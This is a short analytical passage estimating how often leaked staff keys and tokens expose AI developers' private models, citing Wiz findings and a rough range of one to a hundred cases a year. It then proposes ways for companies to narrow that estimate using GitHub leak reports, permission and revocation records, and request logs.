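
Among the AI companies that Wiz analysed, between 2% and 65% had a live leaked secret that opened private models. The lower figure counts only the one confirmed company. The upper figure is based on the assumptions that every company with a leak had one of this kind and that the search missed no leaks.

Accidental leaks probably open an AI developer's private models between about one and a hundred times a year worldwide. The lower figure comes from the three confirmed cases in about three years and is fairly secure. The upper figure depends on the guesses about staff keys and their scope, and could be too low if AI developers' staff leak keys unusually often.

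AI companies could narrow this range with records that many of them already hold. A company in GitHub's partner programme could match the leaked keys GitHub reports to it with staff accounts, then use its permission records to see which models each key could open when it leaked. Its revocation records would show how long each key worked. To get a rate, the company could divide the number of leaked staff keys that could open a private model by the number of staff keys in use. Hugging Face could do the same for leaked tokens whose owners could read an AI developer's private models.

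Finding no leaks would still put an upper limit on the rate. If 20 companies each checked a full year of complete records and found none, the 95% upper limit would be about 3/20, or 0.15 leaks per company per year. To learn whether strangers had used any leaked keys, the companies would also need their request logs, including network addresses, for the whole time each key was active.
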